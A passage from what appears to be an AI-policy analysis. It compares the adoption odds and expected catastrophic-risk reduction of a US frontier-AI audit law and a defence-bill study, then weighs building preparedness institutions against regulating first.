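| The President signs the bill | 50% | 98% |
| **Chance of adoption** | **4.4%** | **60%** |
| It is then kept and carried out | 60% | 50% |
| Cut in catastrophic risk if carried out | 5% | 0.1% |
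| **Expected cut in risk** | **0.13%** | **0.03%** |

The audit law's first two inputs are fairly high because Democrats will control the House and the FRONTIER Act, which includes audits, had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring. The Senate is harder because even united Democrats would need four Republican votes.

A cryptocurrency bill offers a rough comparison for that step. *CLARITY Act Odds Fall From 47% to 32% Across Senate Ladder* (Frances, 2026) reported that in September traders gave the bill a 53 per cent chance of getting more than 50 Senate votes and a 32 per cent chance of getting more than 60. Those odds imply that if the bill got more than 50 votes, it had about a 60 per cent chance of getting more than 60 (32 divided by 53). The House had already passed the bill and the Trump administration was pressing senators to support it, so the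 estimate for an audit law should be lower.

The 50 per cent chance of the President's signature applies only to a bill that at least four Republican senators have already supported, probably in return for some preemption. The figure may look high because Trump said in September that existing powers were adequate, but an analyst who instead estimated his reaction to audit bills in general would count the same obstacle twice.

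The audit law's chance of adoption depends most on the Senate input. Raising that input by ten percentage points lifts the chance from 4.4 to 6.1 per cent, while the same increase at any other step lifts it to 5.3 per cent at most. The study's chances depend on the committee and the final negotiations, because the defence bill itself nearly always passes.

A disaster would change all the inputs together. If a severe AI attack raised them to 90, 90, 70 and 80 per cent, the law's chance of adoption would be 45 per cent. If such an attack had a 10 per cent chance of happening early in the Congress, the overall chance of adoption would be about 8.5 per cent, nearly double the original figure. More than half of that chance would depend on an attack of the kind the law is meant to prevent.

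The last rows of the table show that the measure that is easier to pass is not necessarily the better one. The study is about 14 times as likely to pass as the audit law, but the audit law has over four times the expected benefit because of the assumption that audits would cut the risk 50 times as much. If audits would cut it less than about 11 times as much as the study, the study would rank higher. For example, a study that cut the risk by 0.5 per cent would rank slightly ahead. Nobody has measured either effect, so the ranking depends on the least certain number in the table. An analyst can reasonably report the break-even point and let readers judge whether the effect of audits would exceed it.

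### Preparedness first, or regulation first?

In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, Leicht (2024) argued that safety advocates had pushed for binding rules too early and should have concentrated on building institutions. Rules against dangers that haven't appeared yet impose costs immediately, but any benefits come later. Advocates who describe those dangers vividly lose credibility if the dangers don't appear when predicted, as he thought had happened with AI and engineered pathogens. SB 1047 left opponents who knew each other and had practised their arguments. Government testing institutes, by contrast, gained expertise and respect while making few enemies, and could recommend rules when the danger became clearer.

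Some later events support Leicht's view. President Trump kept the testing institute, and the industry's opposition returned with far more money through Leading the Future. But SB 1047's defeat also led to SB 53 and the RAISE Act within about 15 months. Leicht also conceded that his advice is weaker if AI becomes dangerous suddenly, without smaller disasters first to build support for rules.

The argument against starting with preparedness is that it can replace regulation, as the AI Security Institute mostly has in Britain. If Callander is right that the industry grows harder to regulate each year, delaying regulation is harmful even when the institute does excellent work.

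Whether a study helps or delays a law seems to depend on whether someone is ready and able to act on it. Wiener already had a bill moving through the legislature when Newsom's experts reported, and he added key parts of their advice to it. RAND's 2024 assessment of global catastrophic risk listed a pause among its options for AI, but no legislator had a bill ready that could include one, and the department that commissioned the assessment had no power to act on that option. Campaigners who want a study to lead to regulation could therefore recruit a legislative sponsor first, and ask that the study's terms require draft legislation and set a deadline.

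Campaigners also have limited time, so they should compare what their own effort would change. On the illustrative figures, raising the audit law's chance of adoption by one percentage point would cut expected risk by 0.03 per cent, as much as the study's whole expected benefit. If a year of work could do that, it would be better spent on the audit law than on a study that was likely to pass anyway. If the audit law's chances would not improve before the next election, the year would be better spent on the study.
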